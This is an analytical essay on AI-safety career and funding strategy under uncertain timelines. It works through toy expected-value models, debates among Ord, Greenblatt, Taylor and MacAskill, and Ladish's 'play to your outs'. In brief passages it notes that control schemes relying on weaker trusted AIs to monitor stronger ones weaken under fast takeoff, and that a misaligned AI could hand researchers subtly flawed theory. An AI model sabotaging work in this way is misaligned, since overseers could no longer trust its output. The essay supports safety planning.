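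It isn't obvious that the totals should be equal, but Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns supplies a reason. Let p be the probability of 2033 and x the share of people who prepare for it in the first decade. The two dates then receive work in proportion to x and 2 − x. If success depends on the logarithm of the work done, the planner should maximise

p log x + (1 − p) log(2 − x),

and the best share is x = 2p, up to a maximum of 1. At even odds, everyone prepares for 2033. If 2033 has a probability of 25%, half of them should, and at 10% only one in five. Being able to postpone the later work doubles the early date's share in this case. It doesn't justify ignoring the late date unless the early one is at least 50% likely.

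The toy case fixes the number of people, so it leaves out the best reason for starting late-world work early, which is to train more people. Suppose that, at even odds, 100 of the 500 spend the first decade training newcomers instead. The work for 2033 falls from 5,000 person-years to 4,000. With logarithmic returns, the training is worthwhile if the work for 2043 rises from 5,000 person-years to more than 6,250, which takes a workforce of more than 625 in the second decade. The trainers would therefore have to add more than 125 people, or 1.25 hours of later work for each hour of training. Ord thought an hour could add a hundred. Even if he was far too optimistic, the planner should probably assign some people to training.

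*Broad Timelines* lists many other projects that take years to pay off, including founding a research field, climbing the ladder in government and completing a doctorate. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and it took 17 years to grow to more than 10,000 people. Hard problems can need years of thought too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union once needed to prove to each other that they had scrapped nuclear bombers. Eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half and pulling the halves apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people find ideas like that only after working on a problem for a long time, and that many who now dismiss a verifiable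 US–China agreement on AI have thought about it for less than a day. Forethought likewise warns that planners would lose something by deferring all late-world work.

The foundation's example shows how large that cost can be before waiting becomes a mistake. Suppose the foundation runs the early-focused plan until the end of 2028 and then, if AI R&D isn't fully automated, switches to the late-focused plan. In the early world it gets 9 points. In the other two it gets the late-focused payoffs, minus a share d that it loses by starting late. With probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, this scores

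0.25 × 9 + (0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 8)(1 − d) = 2.25 + 4.8(1 − d).

Starting with the late-focused plan scores 4.8, since that plan scores nothing in the early world. Switching is therefore better if d is below 2.25/4.8, or about 47%.

A two-year delay can reduce a plan's payoff by less than that, even for slow work. Suppose the late-focused plan only recruits students for four-year degrees, and its payoff is proportional to the years they work before full automation. Students who start at the end of 2026 graduate at the end of 2030, and those who start two years later graduate at the end of 2032. If automation in the middle world is equally likely at any time from 2029 through 2036, the first group works 2.25 years on average and the second works 1, a loss of 56%. If automation in the late world comes at the start of 2045, the first group works 14 years and the second works 12, a loss of 14%.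 Weighting these losses by each world's contribution to the 4.8 gives a d of about 31%. Switching then scores 5.5 and wins comfortably.

Starting late loses more if recruits bring in more recruits. When an investment compounds at a yearly rate g, starting two years late loses 1 − 1/(1 + g)² of its value. That is 36% at a growth rate of 25% and 49% at 40%, which is slightly too much because the break-even growth rate is 37%. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* happens to give the same figure as a rough estimate of how fast effective altruist funding grew each year from 2015 to 2021. The growth of a movement's funds is a poor measure of what one foundation's recruiting achieves, but it suggests that the break-even rate isn't far-fetched.

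Rapid growth therefore supports the neglectedness premise but can undermine this one. Whether it does depends on the cause of the growth, which differs between Cotton-Barratt's two models. If new people join because of outside events, such as an alarming product launch, early worlds are neglected and the foundation loses little by recruiting later. If they join because earlier members recruited them, the foundation loses a lot by pausing recruitment for two years.

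The calculation also assumes that the foundation can afford the late-focused plan after paying for the early-focused one. This is reasonable for a foundation with a regular yearly income, or for a researcher, who will still have her working hours in 2029 whatever she did in 2027. It may not hold for a foundation with a fixed endowment. If the foundation has spent half its money by the end of 2028 and payoffs scale with spending, d is 50% before counting any loss from the delay itself. "Do the early work first" is therefore safer advice for people dividing their time than for people spending down savings.

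### What Greenblatt's conclusion needs

In his reply to *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thought that most people should focus on short timelines. He relied partly on the forecast that Levin borrowed, which put the chance of fully automated AI R&D at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also argued that work on short timelines has more leverage because those scenarios are more neglected, easier to target and riskier, and that this work would still be useful if timelines turned out to be longer. He didn't use the premise that work aimed at long timelines can be done later.

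Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is later, at 2038, but forecasts alone don't explain the disagreement. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, with a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Greenblatt's forecast, it keeps 50% if full automation of AI R&D makes it useless. Ord points out that someone's best project is often several times as good as their second best. In such cases neither discount would change the choice, so the case against the book has to come from leverage.

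The foundation's example suggests how much leverage that would take. The forecasts below are approximate, because neither man gave probabilities for these exact periods. Greenblatt's 28% by the end of 2028 is interpolated between his two dates, and the split of his remaining 72% is a guess. Ord's 10% comes from the lower end of his 80% interval, which starts three years after he wrote. He was also forecasting a milestone that should come after full automation of AI R&D, so the table probably understates the probability of his early world. The third column gives the largest d at which starting with the early-focused plan and then switching still beats following any one plan throughout. The last column gives the growth rate at which a two-year delay causes a loss of that size.

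| Probability of early, middle and late worlds | Best plan followed throughout | Largest acceptable d | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.40, 0.35 (the example) | Late-focused, 4.8 | 47% | 37% |
| 0.28, 0.45, 0.27 (Greenblatt, roughly) | All-round, 4.55 | 54% | 47% |
| 0.10, 0.35, 0.55 (Ord, roughly) | Late-focused, 6.15 | 15% | 8% |

On Greenblatt's forecast, following the early-focused plan throughout scores about 4.1, a little less than the all-round plan. It would come first if it removed 10.5 points of risk in the early world instead of 9, or if it were worth 4 points in the middle world instead of 3. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on every premise, but it does depend on his fairly high probabilities and on somewhat more leverage or carry-over than the table assumes. The premise he left out would strengthen his case, because switching plans later supports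 his conclusion unless the delay destroys more than half the value of the later work.

With Ord's forecast, the early-focused plan scores only 2.5. To match the late-focused plan, it would have to remove more than 45 points of risk in the early world, which is impossible if the risk there is 30%. Switching works only if late-world investments compound at less than about 8% a year. Ord agrees that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects blanket advice to avoid anything that takes longer than a year or two to pay off. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he reckoned that the chance of AI arriving first could reduce the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even half, and that a planner should accept the loss if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good.

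Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that people might put a large part of their effort into improving the future in worlds that avoid catastrophe, and that such work might have more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but he is very uncertain about both. In a footnote, he explains that by "most people" he means at least most of the labour supply, weighted by quality. This weighting counts experienced researchers who can start now much more than a first-year undergraduate, who could follow Ord's advice without contradicting Greenblatt's.

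## The argument that longer timelines offer more leverage

In January 2026, in the Forethought note that supplied the scenarios for 2027, 2035 and 2045, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill had already worked out the objection that Greenblatt took most seriously. They accept that early worlds are more neglected and probably riskier. But those premises only concern how much risk a person can remove. A planner also needs to know how good the future would be once that risk is removed, and a future saved in 2027 may be better or worse than one saved in 2045.

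### Two kinds of impact

Taylor and MacAskill divide the good that people can do into two parts. *Takeover impact* comes from making AI takeover less likely. It equals the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. *Trajectory impact* comes from making that future better, for example by preventing an AI-assisted coup. It equals the increase in that future's value multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

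Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future without one, on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If someone's work moves these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the total gain is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

Suppose the work raises P from 0.70 to 0.71 and K from 0.20 to 0.21. The takeover impact is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, and the trajectory impact is 0.71 × 0.01 = 0.0071. The value of each kind of work depends on how the other problem goes. Averting takeover achieves little if a dictator then seizes control of everything, and a plan for good government achieves nothing if AI systems are in charge.

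### The estimate

To compare takeover impact across dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated K for the three scenarios. They assumed that almost all the expected value lies in "near-best" futures, and that any of a few large failures in the next century would put such a future out of reach. K is then the product of the chances of avoiding each failure, given that society has avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell.

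| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future (K), as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

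Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if careful reflection would lead the people who hold them to near-best values. The last row covers societies that fix their values too early or suppress important ideas, and groups with different values that fail to strike good bargains. A fifth factor is the chance of a near-best future once society has avoided all these failures. The authors set it to 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it varies.

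Taylor derives her first row from estimates of which country might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of this and the United States 85%. She puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China dominates and 22% if the United States does, mostly through a coup. China therefore contributes 5 percentage points to the total risk and the United States 18.7, which leaves about a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. For 2045, the American contribution shrinks to about 2.5 points because a slower takeoff makes a coup harder, but the Chinese contribution grows to 25.

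Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157 rather than the published 0.14. Using 0.157 doesn't change the order of the dates, but it makes the result for 2035 about 75% higher than that for 2045, rather than 93%.

Only the ratios matter for takeover impact. A future saved in 2035 is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much as one saved in 2027 by Taylor's estimate, and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. Work on 2027 must reduce takeover risk by 1.29 or 1.54 times as much as work on 2035 to match its value. These thresholds apply if the two dates are equally likely. If 2035 were twice as likely, work on 2027 would have to reduce risk by about 2.6 or 3.1 times as much.

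This moderately weakens the case for acting early. Levin gave worlds before 2029 three times the leverage of those from 2029 to 2036. If that factor measures only the reduction in risk, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 lowers it to 2.3 or 1.9. An early multiplier of only 1.2 was enough to justify his student skipping the master's degree, so she should still skip it.

The foundation's choice also depends more on its forecast than on the value of the future. Here the three dates stand for its three worlds, and the middle world has a value of 1. With probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, MacAskill's values give the early-focused, late-focused and all-round plans 2.9, 3.8 and 3.5 points, the same order as before. Taylor's published values give 3.13, 3.45 and 3.48, so the all-round plan is narrowly best. Replacing her 0.14 with 0.157 makes the late-focused plan narrowly best again. With probabilities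 of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the early-focused plan is best on either author's values.

### How firm the ranking is

Taylor and MacAskill warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date. They initially thought the future would probably be best if AI came late, because worlds where it comes early seem so chaotic. Working through the numbers made them much less sure, mainly because they hadn't fully appreciated how Chinese influence might grow. They think the main lesson is the conceptual one that planners should count the value of the future as well as the risk of losing it.

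The warning is justified, because in Taylor's column for 2027, raising the third factor from 57% to 66% and the fourth from 50% to 57% is enough for 2027 to overtake 2035. She calls her figures for both factors "illegible guesses", meaning that she can't show how she got them from the considerations she lists.

Taylor and MacAskill agree on the order of the dates partly by accident. Most of Taylor's drop from 2035 to 2045 comes from the last factor, because she worries more about AI-driven changes of values that people wouldn't endorse. MacAskill barely changes that factor, and most of his drop comes from the third, because he thinks a Chinese lead would leave fewer people in power and make it less likely that some of them have good values. Their agreement therefore supports the ranking less than it would if they shared a reason and had checked it.

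Another weakness is that K is an average over all worlds without a takeover, while an extra researcher matters only in worlds that would have gone wrong without her. Those worlds are probably less competent than the average survivor and may handle later problems worse. This could favour 2027 because, if a fast takeoff is hard to survive, a world that only just survives one must be fairly competent, whereas a world that only just survives a slow takeoff may not be. Taylor partly allows for this by giving survivors of short timelines extra credit for competence, but she applies that credit to the average survivor.

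Taylor's estimate of K for 2027 is also about five times MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much rarer. This difference doesn't affect which date someone working against takeover should choose, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing between reducing takeover risk and raising K. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70%, raising K by 0.01 is worth 0.007. To match that in 2027, takeover risk would have to fall by 3.3 percentage points using Taylor's estimate, or 16 points using MacAskill's.

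### Which date suits whom

For work against takeover, the 29 to 54% threshold explains why Forethought advises experienced researchers and officials to focus on 2027 and funders to focus on 2035. Taylor and MacAskill think people who can start immediately may well meet the threshold, but they are less convinced that funders can.

The funders' case rests partly on paying for research done by AI, which is barely possible yet. Once an AI system can do a safety researcher's job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without having to find or train anyone. A slow takeoff would give funders longer to use these systems before AI becomes far more capable than people, while a fast one might give them only a few months. Even with more time, funders would have to compete for computing power with companies that want to use the same systems to build better AI, and they would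 need good reason to trust the results.

Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people working on trajectory impact plan for the longest timelines, around 2045. They think takeover is less likely on those timelines, so an improvement to the future is more likely to matter. They don't know whether such improvements will be easier to make, but another decade or two of research might reveal much better opportunities, since people have analysed some of the relevant dangers in depth only in the last few years.

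The bonus for survival may be small, though. If takeover risk were 30% in an early world and 3% in a late one, the chance of survival would rise from 70% to 97%, so an improvement in the late world would be worth 1.39 times as much as the same improvement in the early one. With risks of 30% and 20%, the factor would be only 1.14. The factor is large only for people who think early AI will probably end in takeover.

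Taylor's own figures suggest that people trying to prevent coups should not follow the general advice. She puts the chance that the United States dominates and has a coup at 18.7% for 2027 and about 2.5% for 2045. Preventing one in ten of these coups would therefore reduce the risk by 1.9 percentage points for 2027 and 0.25 for 2045. Even after allowing for the factor of 1.39, prevention would have to be more than five times as hard in 2027 to cancel that advantage. The recommendation better suits work on how people with different values should share resources after AI arrives, because that work is not tied to a danger that peaks early.

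### Growing resources and slower takeoff

More time lets a community accumulate money, train researchers who train others, and learn from its mistakes. Forethought draws on the history of effective altruism for a growth range of 10 to 25% a year, which would multiply resources by between 2.1 and 6 from 2027 to 2035. Forethought acknowledges that a movement can also fizzle out, lose its money or drift from its aims, and would account for these risks in the growth rate.

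The 37% yearly growth in effective altruist funding, which happened to match the foundation's break-even rate, included $16.5 billion from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Without that money, the growth rate was 24%. At that rate, a two-year delay reduces an investment's value by about 35%, so the foundation could still justify doing its early work first.

On Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns, another hour or dollar does less good as the total effort grows, so more resources in total don't mean more leverage for each unit. A funder who earns 7% a year for eight years has 1.7 times as much money. But if the field has grown by 25% a year over the same period, each dollar achieves a sixth as much as before, and the funder's leverage has fallen by about 70%. Waiting is better if a planner's resources grow faster than everyone else's, or if there is too little good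 work to fund today. The second condition is more plausible for a very rich foundation than for a single researcher.

Slower takeoff also raises the value of the future and the chance of survival, while lowering the amount of risk that one more person can remove. It gives institutions more warning and more help from AI systems they can still control. Taylor and MacAskill expect this to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to avoid once they saw them coming, such as pandemics and war, and least with the gradual corruption of human values. But if governments respond well without help from the AI safety community, the community has less left to do.

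Fast takeoff can lower leverage as well as raise it. Many plans for preventing AI takeover use weaker, trusted systems to train, watch and restrain stronger ones, and these plans work less well when capabilities jump. A world where advanced AI arrives early might therefore be both more dangerous and harder to make safe.

A fast takeoff could still follow a late arrival. If today's methods stall and someone finds a much better one in 2040, the world may already have enough chips to run the new systems in huge numbers. Progress could then be very quick, and a planner who had counted on years of warning would not get them.

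### Chinese influence and access to developers

Taylor and MacAskill give two reasons why the United States would lose its lead. China may learn to make advanced chips at home, and a late takeoff is more likely to depend on expanding chip production, where China's industrial strength would help it. A reader on LessWrong complained that they hardly explain the claim.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written to defend a scenario in which AI research takes off in 2027 and 2028, supports the premise for later dates. The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expects little change through 2027. It thinks China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its export controls poorly. Strict enforcement that also covers chipmaking machines could delay this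 to the late 2030s. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if takeoff doesn't happen until the 2030s.

American policy therefore matters about as much here as the passing of time. Similarly, in Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China trails if Washington tightens its controls on chips and on the copying of American models, and competes near the frontier if it doesn't. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends because its models compete with Chinese ones. But the AI Futures Project reached much the same view of export controls, while saying it would prefer both countries to stop racing.

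A stronger China also would not necessarily seek dominance. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout industry and public services rather than to reach AGI, and the country's best models still trail American ones by several months or more. Those aims could change by 2045, but they are a reason to doubt Taylor's assumption that the probability of a decisive Chinese advantage rises from 10% to 50%.

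Even so, correcting that estimate would not make 2045 the best date. If China's chance stayed at 10% and the remaining probability went to the United States, Taylor's first factor for 2045 would rise from 75% to about 90%, and K would rise from 0.157 to 0.19, still well below the 0.27 for 2035. Chinese influence can explain the rest of the gap only through the rows on values and reflection, where its effect is harder to judge. MacAskill even mentions an argument, credited to Taylor, that tight state control of information might protect a society from dangerously persuasive ideas made with AI.

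Forethought lists falling access to developers as a reason to favour earlier dates. Many people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, so new methods have a fair chance of reaching the systems that matter. Developers may also consider unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems might be sentient. A government project would probably be harder to influence, and a Chinese one harder still.

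The value of this access depends on what people want to use it for. A commenter on Greenblatt's reply to Ord claimed that company employees have no power over whether AI goes well, because the companies' structures prevent them from slowing down voluntarily. Another objected that staff at least choose to work there. An employee who can't halt a race might still get a better safety test adopted, so the first commenter's point applies mainly to plans that require a company to stop. Access to governments may also improve while access to companies declines. Someone who thinks the present US administration is unusually hostile to AI regulation has a reason to hope that advanced AI arrives after January 2029, and people now early in their careers will have more influence by then.

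### Ord's case for slow projects

Ord defends slow projects without comparing the value of different futures. After his book *The Precipice* came out, he thought AI was too close for him to write another. He now thinks he gave that concern too much weight, since a one-in-five chance of finishing too late still leaves a book with 80% of its expected value.

The 80% is a little high because it counts the book as fully effective even if AI arrives in the sixth year. If the book's benefits were instead spread evenly over the ten years after it began to have an effect, and stopped when AI arrived, Ord's median of 2038 implies it would keep roughly 60% of its value. That is still a modest loss if the book is several times as good as the author's next-best project.

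He also accepts that early work gets a bonus for neglectedness, which can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Both effects fit in a simple comparison. Let q be the chance that AI arrives within five years. A slow project does no good in that case, and M times as much good as a quick one otherwise. The quick project does k times as much good if AI arrives within five years as if it comes later. The slow project is better if

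M > 1 + kq/(1 − q).

With Ord's q of 20%, the book has to be 1.25 times as good as the quick project if early worlds get no bonus (k = 1), and 1.75 times as good with Levin's ratio of 3. With Greenblatt's 50% chance of full automation within five years, the thresholds rise to 2 and 4. Many good books would meet Ord's threshold, but only an exceptional one would meet Greenblatt's with the early bonus.

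Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. His examples include AI governance, a field Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years before Ord wrote. Ord didn't know then what Dafoe meant by the term, but the field now has hundreds of practitioners whom governments are eager to consult. People tend to remember the fields and books that succeeded, so the M in the formula should be an average that also includes the books nobody read and the organisations that closed after three years.

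### Handing unfinished research to AI

Slow research might be worth doing even if timelines are certain to be short. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) points out that AI systems may be able to finish research that people start. If AI soon does alignment research, somebody has to tell it what to work on. A partly developed theory is a better instruction than a vague goal, and without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. Nesov thinks this applies most to *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of how agents reason and choose, which might otherwise need decades of human effort.

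The commenter Charbel-Raphaël agreed that half a paper is better than nothing but thought that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. He argued that theory takes time away from testing current models and from policy, and that if the theory is wrong, it could send the AI researchers in the wrong direction. He also suspected motivated reasoning, because theorists would welcome an argument that they need not change jobs.

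Other critics asked whether anyone would use the research. One commenter under Nesov's post argued that the leaders of AI companies will decide what their automated researchers do, so theorists should first make their ideas credible to those leaders. Another replied that no company keeps its best models private for long, so outsiders can use them to run the research themselves. That works only if companies keep selling access to new models and outsiders can afford enough computing power. A company might withhold a model because it is too useful for cyberattacks, or because using it in-house earns more than selling access. And if progress accelerates, a model 90 days behind the best one could be far less capable.

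The plan also needs trustworthy AIs to do the research. A misaligned system could produce a subtly flawed theory, and the people who handed over the work might not notice. One commenter concluded that researchers should prepare ways to check a solution as well as preparing the problem itself. Stating a problem precisely, or working out what would count as a proof, helps people direct an AI and catch its errors. Engineering-heavy projects can wait until AI makes engineering much faster, but slow measurements need to start early because even a faster researcher can't go back and collect ten years of data.

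The foundation's example can be adapted to calculate how much of a research project's value must survive a handover to AI researchers. Suppose the late-focused plan paid for theoretical research instead of recruitment, with the same payoffs of 0, 5 and 8. If AI researchers could use the unfinished work, the plan's payoff in the early world would rise from 0 to some fraction of 8. At equal probabilities, the plan has a higher expected payoff than the all-round one if that fraction exceeds 12.5%, just above Charbel-Raphaël's one tenth. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it beats the early-focused plan only if the fraction exceeds 62.5%.

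## Planning for the worlds where success is possible

People who expect AI to end in catastrophe tend to plan for the worlds where humanity still has a chance, even if those worlds are unlikely, because nobody can do much good in a hopeless one. They call this *playing to your outs*, an expression from card games.

### Outs in card games and in AI

In poker, an *out* is an unseen card that would turn a losing hand into a probable winner. A Texas hold'em player with two spades in her hand and two more among the three cards on the table has seen five of the 52 cards. Nine of the other 47 are spades, and any of them would give her a flush (five cards of one suit), so her chance of drawing one next is 9/47, or 19%.

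Players of the fantasy card game Magic: The Gathering use the same idea when they are far behind. Suppose a player will lose within two turns unless she draws a fireball, which would win only if she had already weakened her opponent. Attacking is better than defending, even though defending feels natural because it delays the defeat. Attacking makes the fireball a winning card, and without the fireball she loses anyway. This reasoning holds only if a narrow defeat is worth no more than a heavy one and she knows what is left in her deck.

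Jeffrey Ladish applied the idea to AI in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to a 1 April 2022 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe, and proposed "dying with dignity" as a goal that could still motivate people. He defined dignity as humanity's *log-odds* of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and the log-odds are their logarithm, so doubling the odds always adds the same amount of dignity. Although the post appeared on April Fools' Day, Ladish took most of it seriously because Yudkowsky had said much the same on other days.

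Measured this way, work that looks pointless can still be valuable. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, doubling the odds adds only a tenth of a percentage point. But ten doublings would raise the chance to 51%, with the last one adding 17 points.

Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's. He objected to the name because it made him think of terminally ill patients accepting death, whereas a good Magic player who knows she will probably lose keeps looking for a way to win. This search may take most of the effort. Ladish's examples include searching for alignment methods that might work, finding exceptionally talented researchers, and looking for policies that would provide more time. He admitted that he didn't yet know of any outs.

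Several commenters thought the comparison with Magic failed here. One warned that nobody knows all their outs, so people who bet on the ones they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. Another said that one out might be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary good play beats almost any gamble on a particular card. A third expected that 100 people playing to their outs without shared leadership would undermine one another's efforts.

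The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a more systematic list of outs. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of their "survival stories", one premise is false. For example, scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming that powerful. That would be good luck, but it counts as an out in the card player's sense only if someone's plan can make use of it.

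### The logistic model

Yudkowsky's measure suggests a simple model of where effort does most good. Let p be the chance of success in some world, and suppose that a year of work there raises the natural logarithm of the odds by a small fixed amount, d. The chance of success then rises by about

p(1 − p) × d.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at even odds, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as success becomes hopeless or nearly certain. The graph of p against the log-odds is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle.

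People who agree about timelines can still reach different conclusions under this model. In the table below, a moderate and a pessimist both consider the early world more dangerous than the late one but disagree about how dangerous each one is.

| | Catastrophe in early world | Catastrophe in late world | Gain from early work | Gain from late work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40% | 5% | 0.24d | 0.048d |
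| Pessimist | 98% | 70% | 0.02d | 0.21d |

For the moderate, work on the early world does about five times as much good as work on the late world, while for the pessimist, work on the late world does about eleven times as much good. They still disagree after weighting these gains by the probability of each world, 0.25 for the early one and 0.35 for the late one. The moderate then favours the early world by 3.6 to 1, and the pessimist favours the late world by 15 to 1. In this model, riskier worlds offer more leverage only when success is more likely than not.

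The same reasoning can reverse the foundation's choice. Suppose its payoff table assumes that the risk of catastrophe without any plan is 30% in the early world, 25% in the middle world and 20% in the late world. A pessimist who puts these risks at 98%, 85% and 70% can convert each payoff into a shift in log-odds and apply that shift to her own figures. The last column uses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

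| Plan | Early world | Middle world | Late world | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-focused | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Late-focused | 0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| All-round | 0.6 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 2.8 |

With the original payoffs and the same probabilities, the early-focused plan came first and the late-focused plan last. The pessimist reverses that order, even though she gives the early world a 50% chance.

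Planning for the worlds in which humanity survives leads the pessimist to the right choice but misleads the moderate. If early and late worlds are equally likely, 94% of the pessimist's surviving worlds are late, so she correctly plans for late worlds. Of the moderate's surviving worlds, 61% are late, but humanity would have survived in most of those without his help.

People also disagree about which of these planners is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky is still about as pessimistic as he was in 2022, but a Lawfare reviewer of his latest book considers its central claim unproven because it depends on three open questions. Someone who gives the moderate and the pessimist an equal chance of being right should average their gains. The average is about 0.13d for each world, so that person has almost no reason in the model to prefer either world.

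### If the model is wrong

Nobody has shown that effort shifts log-odds by a fixed amount, and other assumptions are just as easy to defend. An extra safety test that catches a tenth of the dangerous systems missed by other checks removes a tenth of the remaining risk, whatever that risk is. If success requires several things to go right, making one of them 10% more likely raises the overall chance by the same proportion. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of effort adds about the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, in which case the starting chance makes no difference. The table shows which world each assumption favours, and by how much, if the two worlds are equally likely and receive the same total effort.

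| Effect of a unit of work | Moderate | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift in log-odds | Early, 5 times | Late, 11 times |
| Removes a fixed share of the risk | Early, 8 times | Early, 1.4 times |
| Raises the chance of success by a fixed percentage | Late, 1.6 times | Late, 15 times |
| Adds fixed percentage points | Equal | Equal |

The moderate's preference for the early world and the pessimist's preference for the late one therefore both depend on how their projects work. A pessimist who designs safety tests might even have slightly more leverage in the early world.

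The model can also fail when people are unsure how hard the problem is. A 30% chance of success could mean that the outcome is close enough for extra work to change it, or that the problem is probably either very easy or very hard and nobody knows which. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the late world is easy, with success 98% likely, and a 70% chance that it is hard, with success only 1% likely. The overall chance is still 30%, but the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.0196 + 0.7 × 0.0099 = 0.013, in units of d. That is less than the pessimist's 0.02 for the early world, so the late world loses the elevenfold advantage it had in her estimate. In general, uncertainty about p reduces the expected gain by the variance of p. It could reduce the early figure too, but by at most 0.02, compared with up to 0.21 for the late one.

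A year of work can also shift the log-odds further in one world than in another. If the early world is so neglected that the shift there is three times as large, the pessimist's preference for the late world falls from about 11:1 to under 4:1.

### Assumptions that multiply

Yudkowsky anticipated a misuse of this reasoning, in which someone has a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail but decides to act as if it will work, because otherwise everyone dies anyway. His practical objection is that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They assume away each further unpleasant fact for the same reason, usually without keeping count.

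A planner might assume that AI arrives after 2036, that one careful company leads, that its managers listen to her, that today's safety methods still work, and that governents enforce the rules. If these assumptions are independent and each has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A plan that worked only in that world would lower the overall risk by at most 0.24 percentage points, even if it removed all the risk there. The foundation's all-round plan lowers it by 4.6 points when the probabilities are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35.

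Assumptions often support one another, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance that all of them hold. If the first has a 30% chance and each of the others is 80% likely once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is 12%. The planner has to estimate the probability of each assumption given the earlier ones, and include all five in the calculation.

Yudkowsky also thought that a scheme in an untested field is much less likely to work than it looks, and that desperate schemes usually do harm and take resources from better work. He expected that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out to be easier than anyone had predicted, and people who had faced their real situation were ready to use it. This favours work that would help under many kinds of good luck over work that needs one particular kind.

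Ladish accepted the warning, but he distinguished comfortable assumptions from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". He thought any plan that succeeds will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. The expected value formula supports him, since a truly hopeless world doesn't affect which plan is best.

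Wrongly treating some futures as hopeless can lead to a much worse choice of project. Suppose a researcher believes that humanity is lost unless one alignment method works, and she gives it a 10% chance. Her project would lower the risk by 5 points if the method works and do nothing otherwise, so on average it lowers the risk by half a point. A general project that lowers the risk by 1 point whether or not the method works is worth twice as much, but she would pass it over if she treated the other 90% of cases as already lost.

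She can still spend her working week on the method, as long as she keeps believing that it has a 10% chance. If she tells funders that it will work, opposes a slowdown as unnecessary, or refuses to prepare a fallback, she has gone from weighting the world where it works to assuming she is in it. A commenter worried that just a few such people could do serious damage, because a harmful plan is much easier to carry out than a successful one. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to execute them badly, and he thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans. He had spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant criticism.

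### Wagers on very unlikely worlds

A very unlikely world can still determine which plan to choose if a future saved there would be vastly more valuable than one saved elsewhere. Suppose a plan lowers risk by 10 percentage points in a world with a one-in-a-billion chance. It would match the all-round plan's 4.6 points if a future saved in that world were worth 460 million times as much as one saved elsewhere. If the ratio were any higher, the plan for the unlikely world would be the better choice under expected value theory.

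Philosophers have studied such wagers mostly outside AI. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a little money and threatens an astronomical harm if refused. If the threatened harm is large enough, paying has the higher expected value, however implausible the threat is. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) traces the example to Yudkowsky in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2009.

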